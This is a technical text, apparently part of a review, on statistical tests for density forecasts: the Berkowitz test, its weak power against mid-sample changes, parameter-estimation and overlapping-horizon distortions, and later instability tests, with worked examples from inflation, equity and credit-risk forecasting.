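The full-sample test has a little power against these forecasts, because the sample variance fluctuates slightly more than it would under correct forecasts. In a large-sample approximation, the two-restriction test rejects them about 7% of the time and the three-restriction test about 8%, and more data does not raise these rates.

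A shift in the mean is easier to detect. Suppose that the scores have a variance of 1 within each half, but that their mean is +0.5 in the first half and −0.5 in the second, with K = 200. The overall mean is 0. The shift raises the overall variance to 1.25, so the two-restriction statistic is

200 × (1.25 − 1 − ln 1.25) = 5.4,

which is just below 5.99. But neighbouring scores nearly always come from the same half, so they tend to lie on the same side of zero. Their covariance is about 0.25 and their correlation about 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. This adds −200 ln(1 − 0.04) = 8.2, and the three-restriction statistic is 13.5, well above 7.81.

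The test rejects the forecasts because a mean shift looks like autocorrelation. An evaluator who sees a fitted mean of 0 and a ρ of 0.2 would therefore wrongly conclude that errors carry over a little from one period to the next. A correlogram can distinguish the two faults. In a first-order autoregression with ρ = 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.04 at lag two and 0.008 at lag three, whereas with a mean shift it stays close to 0.2 for many lags.

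Full-sample tests are much less able to detect smaller shifts. If the mean moves from +0.25 to −0.25, the two-restriction statistic is 0.4 and the three-restriction statistic is 1.1, although each half alone would still give 6.25, enough for a rejection. Halving the shift divides the statistic for each half by four, but it divides the full-sample statistics by more than twelve.

### A late change

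The most worrying case for a bank is a model that has just stopped working. Suppose that the first 450 of 500 forecasts are correct and that the variance of the scores then doubles. The overall variance is 1.1, and both versions of the statistic equal

500 × (1.1 − 1 − ln 1.1) = 2.3.

The last 50 forecasts alone give 50 × (2 − 1 − ln 2) = 15.3.

In simulations, 50 forecasts are enough to reveal an error of this size. Mitchell and Hall (2005), in *Evaluating, comparing and combining density forecasts using the KLIC*, drew 500 samples of 50 independent normal scores with a variance of 2, and the three-restriction test rejected the null hypothesis in 88% of them. For the full sample of 500 forecasts, the two-restriction test has a power of only about 30%, according to a large-sample approximation.

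Correct forecasts made before a change also delay its detection. Leaving noise aside, if the sample starts when the variance doubles, the two-restriction statistic exceeds 5.99 after 20 forecasts. If the sample also includes 450 earlier, correct forecasts, this takes about 85 forecasts after the change, and with 2,000 earlier forecasts it takes about 165. For a bank that forecasts daily, those delays are one month, four months and eight months.

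The comparison makes the short sample look more useful than it would be in practice, because nobody knows in advance when a model will fail. An evaluator who tried many windows and kept the largest statistic would reject correct forecasts far more than 5% of the time, so the tests later designed to detect failure in part of a sample use higher critical values.

### Skewness and kurtosis

The three averages also miss some errors that stay the same over time. Suppose every PIT is either 0.159 or 0.841, with equal probability and in random order. Correct forecasts could not produce such a series. But the scores are all −1 or 1, with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no autocorrelation, so the statistic is 0.

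Kevin Dowd pointed out in *A Modified Berkowitz Back-test*, a 2004 article in the trade magazine *Risk*, that the test assumes the scores are normal. It does not check their skewness, which measures asymmetry and is 0 for a normal distribution, or their kurtosis, which measures the weight of the tails and is 3 for a normal distribution. His later paper, *A moments-based procedure for evaluating risk forecasting models*, proposed combining tests of the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis.

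A bank can pass the test while badly understating its largest losses. Suppose it forecasts a normal distribution with the right mean and variance, but returns follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom. The portfolio should then lose more than 4.6 standard deviations on one day in a thousand, while the bank's forecast puts that threshold at 3.1.

In *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests*, de Raaij and Raunig (2002) had already measured how often the test misses such faults. They simulated returns from a GARCH process with Student's t errors 10,000 times for each sample size, using samples of 500 to 4,000 observations. They evaluated three wrong forecasts with the three-restriction test, the Jarque–Bera test of normality and an "ARCH test", which regresses each squared score on the previous five to detect clusters of large scores. All the tests had a nominal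 size of 5%.

| Forecast | Three-restriction Berkowitz test | Jarque–Bera test | ARCH test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARCH volatility, normal tails | Rejects 2–4% of the time | Almost always rejects | Almost never rejects |
| Constant volatility, normal tails | Rejects 2–4% of the time | Almost always rejects | Often rejects |
| Overall distribution of the returns, the same every day | Rejects 2–4% of the time | Never rejects | Often rejects |

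The Berkowitz test rejected each of the three forecasts less often than it should reject a correct one. Even 4,000 observations did not help, because none of these faults shows up in the three averages.

de Raaij and Raunig also tried an extension that Berkowitz had suggested, with two lags of the score and two lags of its square. Its rejection rates were only slightly higher when the forecasts missed changes in volatility. In this extension the squares help predict the next score itself. A turbulent day makes a large move likely on the next day but says little about its direction, so the squares have almost nothing to predict.

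The last forecast in the table is the fixed distribution that Diebold and colleagues used to show how a flat histogram can mislead. Banks make a similar forecast when they estimate value at risk by "historical simulation", which applies 500, 1,000 or more past market movements to today's portfolio and weights them equally. If the overall distribution is stable, such a model passes both the Berkowitz test and a normality test even though its forecasts don't respond to changes in volatility.

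### How much a normality test adds

The Jarque–Bera statistic combines the sample skewness S and the sample kurtosis κ:

(K/6) × [S² + (κ − 3)²/4].

In large samples of normal scores it follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so its 5% critical value is also 5.99.

A change in variance affects this statistic because a mixture of calm and turbulent periods has fat tails. For scores with a variance of 0.5 and then 1.5, the average fourth power is 3 × (0.5² + 1.5²)/2 = 3.75. The overall variance is 1, so this is also the kurtosis. With K = 250 the statistic is

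(250/6) × (0.75²/4) = 5.9,

just below the critical value. Once noise is included, the test would reject these forecasts roughly half the time. This is a large improvement on the Berkowitz test's 7%, but weak compared with the 24.1 and 11.8 from the separate halves.

In the example where the variance doubles late in the sample, the kurtosis is only 3.22 and the Jarque–Bera statistic is 1.0, so a normality test is of little help. Such a test also ignores the order of the scores, so it cannot distinguish a change in variance from forecasts whose tails were too thin throughout. An ARCH test uses the order, but a single change in variance produces only a weak correlation between neighbouring squared scores, 0.09 in the example with variances of 0.5 and 1.5.

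Using two tests also creates more false alarms. If an evaluator runs the Berkowitz and Jarque–Bera tests, each at the 5% level, and rejects the forecasts if either test does, the chance of rejecting correct forecasts is almost 10%.

Evaluators combine several tests when they assess density forecasts. Crisóstomo and Couso (2017), in *Financial density forecasts*, applied the Berkowitz, Jarque–Bera and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to 15 methods of forecasting the Spanish share index IBEX 35, using 254 monthly forecasts from 1995 to 2016. They warned that, in small samples, a failure to reject a model may only reflect the tests' low power. With about 254 observations, the Jarque–Bera test has an even chance of detecting that the variance tripled halfway through the sample.

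### An average divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence describes more generally what the test misses. Let D_t be the divergence of the forecast density from the true density in period t. The true density is unknown, but an identity Berkowitz proved lets us write D_t in terms of the normal score z_t, as D_t = E[ln p_t(z_t) − ln φ(z_t)], where E is the expected value under the true distribution, p_t is the true density of z_t, and φ is the standard normal density.

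Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu (2007) used this identity in *Comparing Density Forecast Models* to estimate the average of D_t from the scores. They had circulated the work since 2003, and Mitchell and Hall built on an early version. Mitchell and Hall stated that the Berkowitz test statistic is 2K times an estimated average divergence. The "KLIC" in Mitchell and Hall's title stands for the Kullback–Leibler information criterion, another name for the divergence.

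The estimate is accurate only if the scores really follow the model that the test fits, with the same parameters throughout. For the two-restriction version, the true average divergence is the sum of three terms, none of them negative:

- the average divergence between each period's score distribution and the distribution of all the scores together;
- the divergence between that overall distribution and a normal distribution with the same mean and variance;
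- the divergence between that normal distribution and the standard normal.

The test estimates only the last term, because pooling the periods removes the first and fitting a normal distribution removes the second. The table below compares the statistics with 2K times the full average divergence for the three examples, again without noise.

| Change in the scores | K | 2K × average divergence | Two-restriction statistic | Three-restriction statistic |
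|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 0.5, then 1.5 | 250 | 36.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean +0.5, then −0.5 | 200 | 50.0 | 5.4 | 13.5 |
| Variance 1, then 2 in the last tenth | 500 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Bao and colleagues thought Berkowitz's assumption of normal errors in the autoregression was too restrictive. They kept the autoregression but gave its errors a more flexible density, formed by multiplying a normal density by the square of a polynomial and rescaling the result to integrate to 1. With enough polynomial terms, this density can reproduce skewness, fat tails and other departures from normality. Each polynomial coefficient adds a degree of freedom to the test, which reduces to Berkowitz's when there are no polynomial terms.

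They applied this test to 80 models of daily returns on the S&P 500 and NASDAQ indices, each pairing one of ten distributions with one of eight volatility models. Each model produced 1,700 forecasts from September 1996 to June 2003, based on the previous 1,703 days. The test rejected all 80 models for both indices at the 5% level. For the S&P 500, a mixture of two normals with a volatility model that allows for slowly fading shocks had the lowest estimated divergence, 0.0056. The usual GARCH model with normal errors had a divergence of 0.0277, about five times as large.

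A more flexible density can recover the divergence that Berkowitz's test loses by fitting a normal distribution, but not what it loses by pooling the sample. In the example where the variance goes from 0.5 to 1.5, the average divergence is 0.072, but the pooled distribution of the scores diverges from the standard normal by only 0.009, so even a perfect estimate of the pooled distribution would miss seven-eighths of the divergence. Likewise, the S&P 500 results are averages over a boom and a crash in technology shares, and a low average does not show that a model did well in both.

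Bao and colleagues recommended the scores for judging one model and the log score for comparing several. A model's average log score measures its divergence from the true density, apart from a term that depends only on the true density. That term is the same for every model, so it cancels out in a comparison. With the log score, they found strong evidence that some of the other models beat normal GARCH for the S&P 500 (a p-value of 0.007). The evidence for the NASDAQ was weaker, with p-values of 0.145 and 0.097 from two versions of the test.

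### The Bank of England and NIESR fan charts

Mitchell and Hall applied the Berkowitz test to two forecasts of British inflation about a year ahead, the Bank of England's fan chart and one from the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR). They had 42 quarterly forecasts from each, issued from early 1993 to mid-2003, and looked separately at the 24 issued after the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee took charge of its forecasts in 1997. They relied on the two-restriction version of the test because year-ahead forecasts issued every quarter overlap.

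NIESR's forecasts had not adjusted to a change around 1993, when inflation became much less volatile. NIESR forecast a normal distribution whose variance came from its own past errors, and until 2002 it used errors going back to 1982, so the distributions were far too wide. Mitchell and Hall therefore also tested a revised series, with the same central forecasts but a standard deviation calculated from only the latest 20 quarters of errors.

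| Forecast | Average divergence, all 42 | p-value | Average divergence, last 24 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.14 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| NIESR, as published | 0.43 | below 0.001 | 0.75 | below 0.001 |
| NIESR, revised | 0.02 | 0.435 | 0.03 | 0.534 |

The test rejected NIESR's published forecasts in both periods and did not reject the revised ones in either. It detected the fault because the distributions were too wide for most of the sample, so the errors did not cancel. NIESR did not switch to more recent errors until 2002, but it could have acted much earlier. Mitchell and Hall cite separate work in which Mitchell found that repeated checks of the forecast errors as they arrived would have revealed the fall in variance towards the end of 1996.

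The Bank's forecasts failed the test over the full period and passed it from 1997, but much of the difference comes from the smaller sample rather than from better forecasts. The average divergence fell only from 0.14 to 0.10. With 42 forecasts, a divergence of 0.10 would give a statistic of 8.4, enough for a rejection.

NIESR's revised forecasts were better than the Bank's by estimated divergence, and Mitchell and Hall found the difference statistically significant. But the Bank's forecasts had the better average log score over the full period, at −0.83 compared with −1.21 for NIESR's revised forecasts (higher is better). The Bank's central forecasts were also closer to the outcomes, with a root mean squared error of 0.53 percentage points compared with NIESR's 0.83.

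Mitchell and Hall showed that the two measures should agree in theory, but only if the evaluator knows the true density of the scores in each period. A single normal distribution fitted to all the scores can show that a forecaster's stated uncertainty was about right on average, but not whether another forecaster with the same information could have issued narrower distributions that were also correct.

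### A test without an autoregression

The autoregression is also restrictive because it allows only a straight-line relationship between neighbouring scores. In *A likelihood ratio and Markov chain‐based method to evaluate density forecasting*, Li and Andersson (2020) replaced it with a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each state depends only on the state before. Their test extends Christoffersen's check on whether value-at-risk breaches cluster. According to the 2014 working-paper version, it also refines an earlier method by Kenneth Wallis that sorts forecasts into a contingency table.

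In its general form, a test of this kind divides the interval from 0 to 1 into c cells of equal width and records which cell each PIT falls into. If the forecasts are correct, the next PIT falls into any given cell with probability 1/c, wherever the last one fell. Let N_ij be the number of times that a PIT in cell i is followed by one in cell j, and let q_ij be that number as a share of all the moves out of cell i. The likelihood-ratio statistic is

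2 Σ N_ij ln(c × q_ij),

where the sum runs over all pairs of cells. It has c(c − 1) degrees of freedom. The statistic responds both to cells that fill up too often and to any pattern in the moves between them. For example, it can detect that extreme outcomes tend to follow extreme outcomes in either direction, which an autoregression would miss.

Li and Andersson reported that their test had very high power against both wrong distributions and dependence. When the scores followed an autoregression, as Berkowitz's model assumes, their test was only slightly less powerful than his.

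The Markov chain still has one set of transition probabilities for the whole sample, so changes can cancel out there too. Ignoring noise, with four cells and 250 forecasts, the change in variance from 0.5 to 1.5 gives a statistic of about 2.4, well below the critical value of 21.0 for 12 degrees of freedom. More cells would describe the tails better, but ten cells require 90 free probabilities, and 250 forecasts provide only 249 transitions to estimate them.

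## False alarms from estimated parameters, short samples and overlapping horizons

The Berkowitz test can reject forecasts even if the data-generating process never changed. Errors in estimated parameters, overlapping forecast horizons and very small samples can distort the statistic, so anyone using the test to look for change has to rule these out as causes of a rejection.

### A mean estimated from 50 observations

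Suppose that outcomes are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A forecaster knows the standard deviation but not the mean, estimates the mean from M = 50 past observations, and uses that estimate for the next K = 400 forecasts. The standard error of the estimate is 1/√50, or 0.14. If the estimate is wrong by exactly one standard error, the scores have a mean 0.14 away from zero. Leaving noise aside, the two-restriction statistic is

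400 × 0.14² ≈ 8,

which is above the critical value of 5.99. The forecaster chose the right model, estimated it properly and still failed the test.

The squared standard error is 1/M, so an error of one standard error adds K/M to the statistic. If the forecaster also estimates the standard deviation, an error of one standard error there adds roughly another K/M. For a given M, collecting more outcomes therefore makes a rejection more likely. De Raaij and Raunig noted that estimation errors should distort the PITs only slightly when the estimation sample is large, but for the test the sample must also be large relative to the number of forecasts.

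The table below gives the chance that the two-restriction test rejects such forecasts at the 5% level, according to a large-sample approximation.

| K/M | Only the mean estimated | Mean and standard deviation estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 7% |
| 1 | 14% | 22% |
| 8 | 47% | 72% |

### Re-estimating as new data arrive

Many forecasters update their estimates every period, using either all the data so far (an expanding window) or only the latest M observations (a rolling window). In the example with K = 400 and M = 50, an expanding window lowers the rejection rate from 47% to about 5%. The scores are then independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance barely above 1.

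With a rolling window, the false-alarm rate falls to about 1.5%, below the nominal 5%. Each outcome raises or lowers its own score, and then the forecaster's average of the last 50 outcomes subtracts one-fiftieth of it from each of the next 50 scores. These effects cancel except near the ends of the sample, so the average score stays much closer to zero than it would for a forecaster who knew the true mean. The test then loses nearly all its power to detect a bias.

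A rolling window does not remove every effect of estimation. If the forecaster also estimates the standard deviation and issues a normal forecast without allowing for error in either estimate, the forecasts are slightly too narrow in every period, and the scores have a variance of about 1.06. Leaving noise aside, the test would reject these forecasts after about 3,100 periods.

Corradi and Swanson (2005) reviewed the general theory in *Predictive Density Evaluation*. When K is small relative to M, parameter error has a negligible effect on the test under either updating scheme. When the two are of similar size, the effect remains however much data the evaluator has, and its size depends on the scheme. One measure of the effect is the variance of √K times the average parameter error. In the example, this variance is 8 if the forecaster never updates the mean and 0.96 with a rolling window.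 With an expanding window it is 1.45, from the review's formula 2[1 − (M/K) ln(1 + K/M)].

### Correcting the test for estimation error

One way to deal with estimation error is to ask whether the model would be correct at its best parameter values, and to allow for the error in the critical values. Much of this work uses tests of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov type. Let V(r) be √K times the gap between the share of PITs at or below r and r itself. When the evaluator estimates the parameters from the same K observations, approximately

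V(r) = V₀(r) + g(r) × √K × (parameter error),

where V₀(r) is the gap at the true parameters and g(r) measures how much a small change in the parameters moves the forecast probability at that point. The second term depends on the model and on the unknown parameters, so no single table of critical values covers every case.

In *Testing Parametric Conditional Distributions of Dynamic Models* (2003), Jushan Bai showed how to remove this term. For each r, the method subtracts from V(r) a correction calculated from the slope of g and the observed gaps. In large samples, the result behaves like a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk) whatever the model and its parameters, so one table of critical values works for every model. The correction can be hard to compute for some models. As Corradi and Swanson point out, it also requires forecasts that use all the relevant history, and the test may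 fail to detect PITs that are uniform but dependent.

Corradi and Swanson's own test keeps the second term and finds critical values with a bootstrap, which generates artificial samples from the real one. The evaluator draws blocks of consecutive observations at random, joins them into a new series, re-estimates the parameters on it and recalculates the statistic, adjusting it to reflect what correct forecasts would produce. The blocks preserve most of the dependence between neighbouring periods, so the test remains valid when forecasts leave out some useful history but are correct given the information they use. In their simulations, as few as 100 artificial samples worked well. But unlike Bai's method, the test assumes a stationary process, one whose probability laws stay the same over time, which is a problem when the evaluator is looking for change.

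*Moment tests for density forecast evaluation in the presence of parameter estimation* (Chen, 2011) gives similar corrections for tests based on averages of transformed PITs, with separate versions for full-sample and out-of-sample evaluation.

### Testing the forecasts as issued

The other approach treats estimation error as part of the forecast. In *Alternative Tests for Correct Specification of Conditional Predictive Densities* (2016; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2019), Rossi and Sekhposyan tested whether each forecast distribution, with the parameters the forecaster used, equals the true distribution for its period. If it does, one-step PITs are independent and uniform, so the test needs no correction. They proved that the Berkowitz test's usual critical values also remain valid under this null hypothesis.

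Under this null hypothesis, the 47% rejection rate in the example is power, because the forecasts have the wrong mean. A rejection applies to the combination of model, estimation method and window length, so the same model may fail with M = 50 and pass with M = 200. The test is therefore useful to a bank that wants to know whether its published forecasts are reliable, but less useful for finding out whether the process has changed, because a short estimation window alone may cause a rejection.

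Contributors to the Survey of Professional Forecasters combine undisclosed models with judgement, so an evaluator has to test their forecasts without correcting for errors in the models' parameters. Rossi and Sekhposyan's tests rejected the survey's average distributions for inflation in both the current and the following year. They also rejected the output growth distributions for the current year, but not for the following year.

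The simulations covered two statistics, the largest value of |V(r)| and the average of V(r)² over all r. Each was simulated 5,000 times for every combination of estimation sample size (25 to 200 observations) and number of forecasts (25 to 1,000). The table shows the range of rejection rates for correct forecasts at a nominal 5% level, using large-sample critical values.

| Simulated process | Rejection rates for correct forecasts |
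|---|---|
| One predictor, independent over time | 4.1–6.0% |
| One persistent predictor, based on US output growth | 2.1–6.7% |
| Changing volatility | 4.0–5.9% |
| Two-step forecasts with dependent PITs | 4.6–13.5% |

The null hypothesis is true in the simulations only because the data come from an unusual process, whose mean or variance in each period equals the forecaster's latest estimate. The simulations therefore show that the tests have about the right size for one-step forecasts, but they don't show how often a good model with ordinary estimation error would fail.

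The tests had modest power against fat tails. With 960 forecasts and M = 40, the largest-gap test rejected normal forecasts 49% of the time when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and 7% with ten.

### Why correct multi-step forecasts have dependent PITs

Suppose a variable is a random walk with independent normal steps, and each quarter a forecaster issues the correct distribution for its value four quarters ahead. The forecast error is the sum of the next four steps. The errors of two successive forecasts share three steps, so their scores have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation is 0.5 for forecasts two quarters apart, 0.25 for forecasts three quarters apart, and zero for forecasts four or more quarters apart.

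Knüppel (2011), in *Evaluating the calibration of multi-step-ahead density forecasts using raw moments*, gives the general formula for linear processes with normal shocks. The score of a correct h-step forecast is

z_t = (b₀ε_t + b₁ε_{t−1} + … + b_{h−1}ε_{t−h+1})/s,

where the ε are independent shocks, each b is the weight of a past shock in the outcome, and s scales the variance to 1. Scores less than h periods apart generally have shocks in common, while scores further apart have none.

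The restriction ρ = 0 is therefore wrong for these forecasts. In the random-walk example, 40 correct forecasts give an independence statistic of about −40 ln(1 − 0.75²) = 33, far above the critical value of 3.84.

The two-restriction test, which leaves out ρ and tests only the mean and variance, still rejects these correct forecasts 41% of the time in a large-sample approximation. Neighbouring scores move together, so their average has four times the variance it would have if they were independent.

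Macroeconomists often use a variant that estimates ρ freely and tests only whether the scores have mean 0 and overall variance 1. Knüppel lists Mitchell and Hall's study of the fan charts as one example. The statistic is twice the difference between the maximum log-likelihood and the log-likelihood with μ = 0 and σ² = 1 − ρ̂², where ρ̂ is the estimated autocorrelation. Evaluators compare it with a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

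This variant assumes that correlation dies away gradually, as in an autoregression, whereas the correlation between correct h-step scores stops at lag h. The test's size is therefore wrong even in large samples. In one of Knüppel's two-step examples, the variant rejected correct forecasts only 2.3% of the time in the limit, compared with a nominal 5%. A similar calculation for the four-quarter random walk gives about 1%. When the scores did follow a strongly persistent autoregression, the variant rejected too often in small samples, more than 9% of the time.

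### Knüppel's moment tests

Knüppel's solution, which Knüppel published in a journal in 2015, requires no model of the dependence. The evaluator first rescales each PIT to y_t = √12(u_t − ½). If the forecasts are correct, y_t is uniform with mean 0 and variance 1, and the averages of y, y², y³ and y⁴ should be close to 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. Let D be the vector of differences between the observed and expected averages. The statistic is

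K × D′Ω⁻¹D,

where Ω is an estimate of the long-run covariance matrix, which adds the covariances between different periods to those within a period. In large samples the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each average tested. In the version that Knüppel recommends, the evaluator calculates separate statistics for the odd and even powers and adds them, because the two groups are uncorrelated in the long run when the forecasts are correct.

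Knüppel measured how often the tests rejected correct forecasts, using 200,000 simulated samples of 50 to 1,000 observations for each setting. With all four moments, the recommended test rejected at most 7.3% of the time, though the rate was often below 1% for 50 strongly dependent observations. Using normal scores instead of rescaled PITs raised the rate to between 13% and 35% with four moments and 200 observations, because fourth powers of normal scores are occasionally enormous.

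The variant of the Berkowitz test was usually more powerful when a forecast had the wrong mean or variance. The four-moment test detected more kinds of error, including a forecast density that had several peaks but the correct first four moments. With 50 strongly dependent observations, all the tests had little power. After size adjustment, even the best test detected only 11% of cases in which the mean was wrong by half a standard deviation. The method also does not account for parameter error, although Knüppel thought that Chen's formulas could correct for it.

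Rossi and Sekhposyan handle dependence by simulating critical values from an estimated long-run covariance. They used this method for the two-step results in the table above. Evaluators can also split the PITs into subsequences of forecasts at least h periods apart, but this loses some power.

Allowing for dependence makes some changes harder to detect. In the earlier example where the mean of the scores moved from +0.5 to −0.5, most of the three-restriction statistic came from ρ, but autocorrelation is no longer evidence of a fault when forecasts overlap. A shift in the mean also increases the estimated long-run covariance, which reduces Knüppel's statistic.

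### Ten years of credit losses

The chi-squared approximation is less accurate in small samples. It implies that the two-restriction statistic averages 2 when the forecasts are correct, but the actual average is 2.02 with 100 forecasts, 2.21 with ten and 2.47 with five. The resulting increase in false alarms is fairly small, and an evaluator can remove it by simulating critical values, as a later version of the test does for rolling windows.

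The effect on power is a bigger concern, especially for credit-risk models, which forecast yearly. In *Evaluating credit risk models using loss density forecasts* (2003), Frerichs and Löffler tested whether ten annual losses could give enough power. They simulated a portfolio of 10,000 equal loans, each with a 1% chance of default within a year. A borrower defaulted when the value of its assets fell below a threshold, and asset values depended partly on a common economic factor. The true correlation between any two borrowers' asset values was 5%. Frerichs and Löffler generated 10,000 loss histories and applied the two-restriction test at the 10% level to models that assumed other correlations.

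| Correlation assumed by the model | Defaults exceeded in 1% of years, according to the model | Rejections with ten years of losses | Rejections with five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 181 | 91% | 72% |
| 5% (true) | 321 | 12% | 15% |
| 10% | 468 | 43% | 30% |
| 20% | 753 | 97% | 74% |

The 20% assumption mattered because the Basel Committee considered it consistent with industry practice, while studies of loan data usually found much lower figures. Ten years of losses were enough to distinguish 20% from 5%, but those two assumptions imply very different losses in a bad year. A model that assumed 10% still overstated defaults in such a year by almost half, yet it passed the test more often than not.

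The test also had less power when the model covered credit rating changes and uncertain recoveries as well as defaults. It then rejected the 20% assumption 68% of the time.

Dependence between years is hard to detect with ten observations. When the common factor had an autocorrelation of 0.5 and the model assumed none, the three-restriction test rejected the model only 38% of the time. The estimate of the autocorrelation ρ is biased downwards in short samples, with a median of −0.114 for ten independent scores, so Frerichs and Löffler used that value instead of zero as the null hypothesis. Including ρ in the test when there was no autocorrelation reduced the power against the 10% assumption from 43% to 35%.

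Errors in different parts of a portfolio can also cancel out. In another experiment, half the borrowers had an asset correlation of 2% and the other half 9%, while the model assumed 5% for everyone. The test of total losses rejected this model only 12% of the time. When Frerichs and Löffler tested the two halves jointly, using simulated critical values, they rejected it 96% of the time.

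## Tests for forecasts that fail in only part of the sample, 2013 to 2017

The Berkowitz test and its refinements compare forecasts with outcomes over the whole evaluation period. Between 2013 and 2017, econometricians published tests that also compare parts of the period with one another, so that errors in one part cannot cancel errors in another. These tests use the PITs directly instead of normal scores.

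### Correct at every date

The null hypothesis of the Berkowitz test is that the scores at every date are independent and standard normal. But the test checks only three averages, so forecasts that are correct on average usually pass. In *Conditional Predictive Density Evaluation in the Presence of Instabilities*, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2013) built a test whose null hypothesis is that the forecast distribution is correct at each date in the evaluation period. Their test has power against forecasts that are correct only on average.

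Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, gives an example of forecasts that fail in only part of the sample. A forecaster always predicts that a country's output will grow at its average rate. The errors are zero in normal times, positive in expansions and negative in recessions, so they can average zero and make the forecasts look unbiased. The year-ahead distributions for US output growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters show a similar pattern. They generally covered the outcome in normal times but were too optimistic in the recessions of 2001 and 2007–09.

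Rossi advises against testing instead whether the parameters of the forecasting model have changed, because a change in parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in forecasting performance. Suppose the outcome equals βx plus an independent error, where x is normal with mean 0, and the forecaster ignores x. The variance of the outcome is β² times the variance of x, plus the variance of the error. If β doubles while the standard deviation of x halves, the outcome has the same distribution as before and the forecasts are just as good. The forecasts get worse, however, if x becomes more volatile while β stays the same.

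### The cost of searching

An evaluator who suspects a temporary failure could calculate the Berkowitz statistic in many windows and keep the largest value. The usual chi-squared table doesn't apply to that value. With ten separate windows, each tested at the 5% level, correct forecasts fail at least one test about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Sliding a window along the sample one forecast at a time creates hundreds of overlapping tests and makes a false alarm even more likely.

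González-Rivera and Sun (2017), in *Density forecast evaluation in unstable environments*, calculated how much higher the critical value has to be. If each window covers a share m of the sample, a standardised average in the window ending at point s behaves in large samples like

[W(s) − W(s − m)]/√m,

where W is a Brownian motion. They simulated this process 2,000 times for each m and recorded its largest absolute value. The last column below interpolates between their percentiles.

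| Window | 5% critical value for the largest absolute value | Chance that correct forecasts exceed 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| One window, fixed in advance | 1.96 | 5% |
| Sliding window, 90% of the sample | 2.41 | 11% |
| Sliding window, 50% of the sample | 2.87 | 32% |
| Sliding window, 10% of the sample | 3.50 | 93% |

The same limit applies to the average normal score in a sliding window. The two-restriction Berkowitz statistic also includes the variance, so it can more easily become large by chance. With windows of a tenth of the sample, its critical value is between 15 and 16 under a large-sample approximation, compared with 5.99 for a single window.

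In the earlier example where the variance of the scores doubled for the last 50 of 500 forecasts, those 50 alone gave a statistic of 15.3. An evaluator who knew which forecasts to test would detect the change about 90% of the time, while one who had to search for them would detect it slightly more than half the time. The full-sample test would detect it only about 30% of the time.

A researcher who picks a subsample by eye is also searching over subsamples. Diebold, Tay and Wallis noticed in 1999 that the errors in the Survey of Professional Forecasters' inflation distributions changed over time, but Rossi and Sekhposyan point out that the subsamples in that study were chosen informally. If the data influenced that choice, the critical value has to allow for the search.

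### Partial sums of the PITs

For any number r between 0 and 1, let 1{u_t ≤ r} equal 1 if the PIT is at or below r, and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is correct, this indicator has an expected value of r. Rossi and Sekhposyan add up its deviations from r over the first part of the sample, up to a share τ of the K forecasts:

V(τ, r) = (1/√K) Σ [1{u_t ≤ r} − r], with the sum running from t = 1 to τK.

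At τ = 1, this is V(r), the full-sample gap that Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests use. The new statistic combines the full-sample gap with a comparison of the periods before and after a candidate break at τ:

Q(τ, r) = [V(τ, r) − τV(1, r)]² + V(1, r)².

The second term grows when the forecasts are wrong on average. To see what the first term measures, let s₁ be the share of PITs at or below r before the candidate break and s₂ the share after it. The expression in square brackets equals

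√K × τ(1 − τ)(s₁ − s₂),

so the term is zero if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart.

Suppose there are 100 forecasts, and one of the first 50 PITs and nine of the last 50 are at or below 0.1. The overall share is 10%, so the second term is zero. But V(0.5, 0.1) is (1 − 5)/10 = −0.4, so the first term is 0.16.

The break date is unknown, so the test computes Q at many values of τ and r. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov version uses the largest Q, and the Cramér–von Mises version integrates Q over τ and r, in effect averaging it. In their applications, Rossi and Sekhposyan placed the candidate breaks between 15% and 85% of the way through the sample and used r = 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. An evaluator who cares only about large losses can restrict r to the lower tail.

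The critical values depend on the forecasting model and on any dependence between the PITs, so the evaluator simulates them:

1. Estimate Ω(r₁, r₂), the long-run covariance between the deviations at levels r₁ and r₂, with an adjustment for errors in the estimated parameters.
2. Draw random normal values with covariance [min(τ₁, τ₂) − τ₁τ₂]Ω(r₁, r₂) to stand for the expression in square brackets, and independent normal values with covariance Ω(r₁, r₂) to stand for V(1, r).
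3. Square and add them, as in the formula for Q, and record the largest value and the average.
4. Repeat many times and take the 95th percentile of each.

Since τ(1 − τ) is never more than ¼, the first term of Q is on average at most a quarter as large as the second when the forecasts are correct. Noise in the second, full-sample term can therefore hide a real change.

This matters in the earlier example, where the variance of the scores rose from 0.5 to 1.5 halfway through 250 forecasts. Without noise, the largest value of Q is 0.35. The critical value for the second term alone is 1.84 if the PITs are independent, the parameter error is negligible and the search covers every r. The critical value for the sum cannot be lower. At this rate, the largest-value test needs more than 1,300 forecasts to detect the change, although the Berkowitz test would reject on either half of the original sample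 alone.

### How the partial-sum tests performed

Rossi and Sekhposyan checked the size of their tests with 500 simulated samples for each combination of M and K, using values from 100 to 1,000 for both. At a nominal 5% level, the tests rejected a correct autoregression 2–5% of the time and a model that left out the second of two lags 6–12% of the time. The rejections of the second model are also wrong, because its forecasts are correct given the history they use and so satisfy the null hypothesis.

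The power experiments used M = 500 and K = 100, again with 500 samples each. They compared the new tests with full-sample tests, which keep only the second term of Q, and tests for change, which keep only the first. Each cell below gives the rejection rate of the largest-value version, then that of the average version.

| Fault in the forecasts | Both terms | Full sample only | Change only |
|---|---|---|---|
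| Skewness missed throughout | 50% / 60% | 52% / 61% | 3% / 4% |
| True mean and standard deviation 50% higher than before, then 50% lower | 66% / 47% | 52% / 33% | 88% / 85% |
| Skewed shocks added in the last 20 periods | 27% / 29% | 21% / 24% | 33% / 41% |
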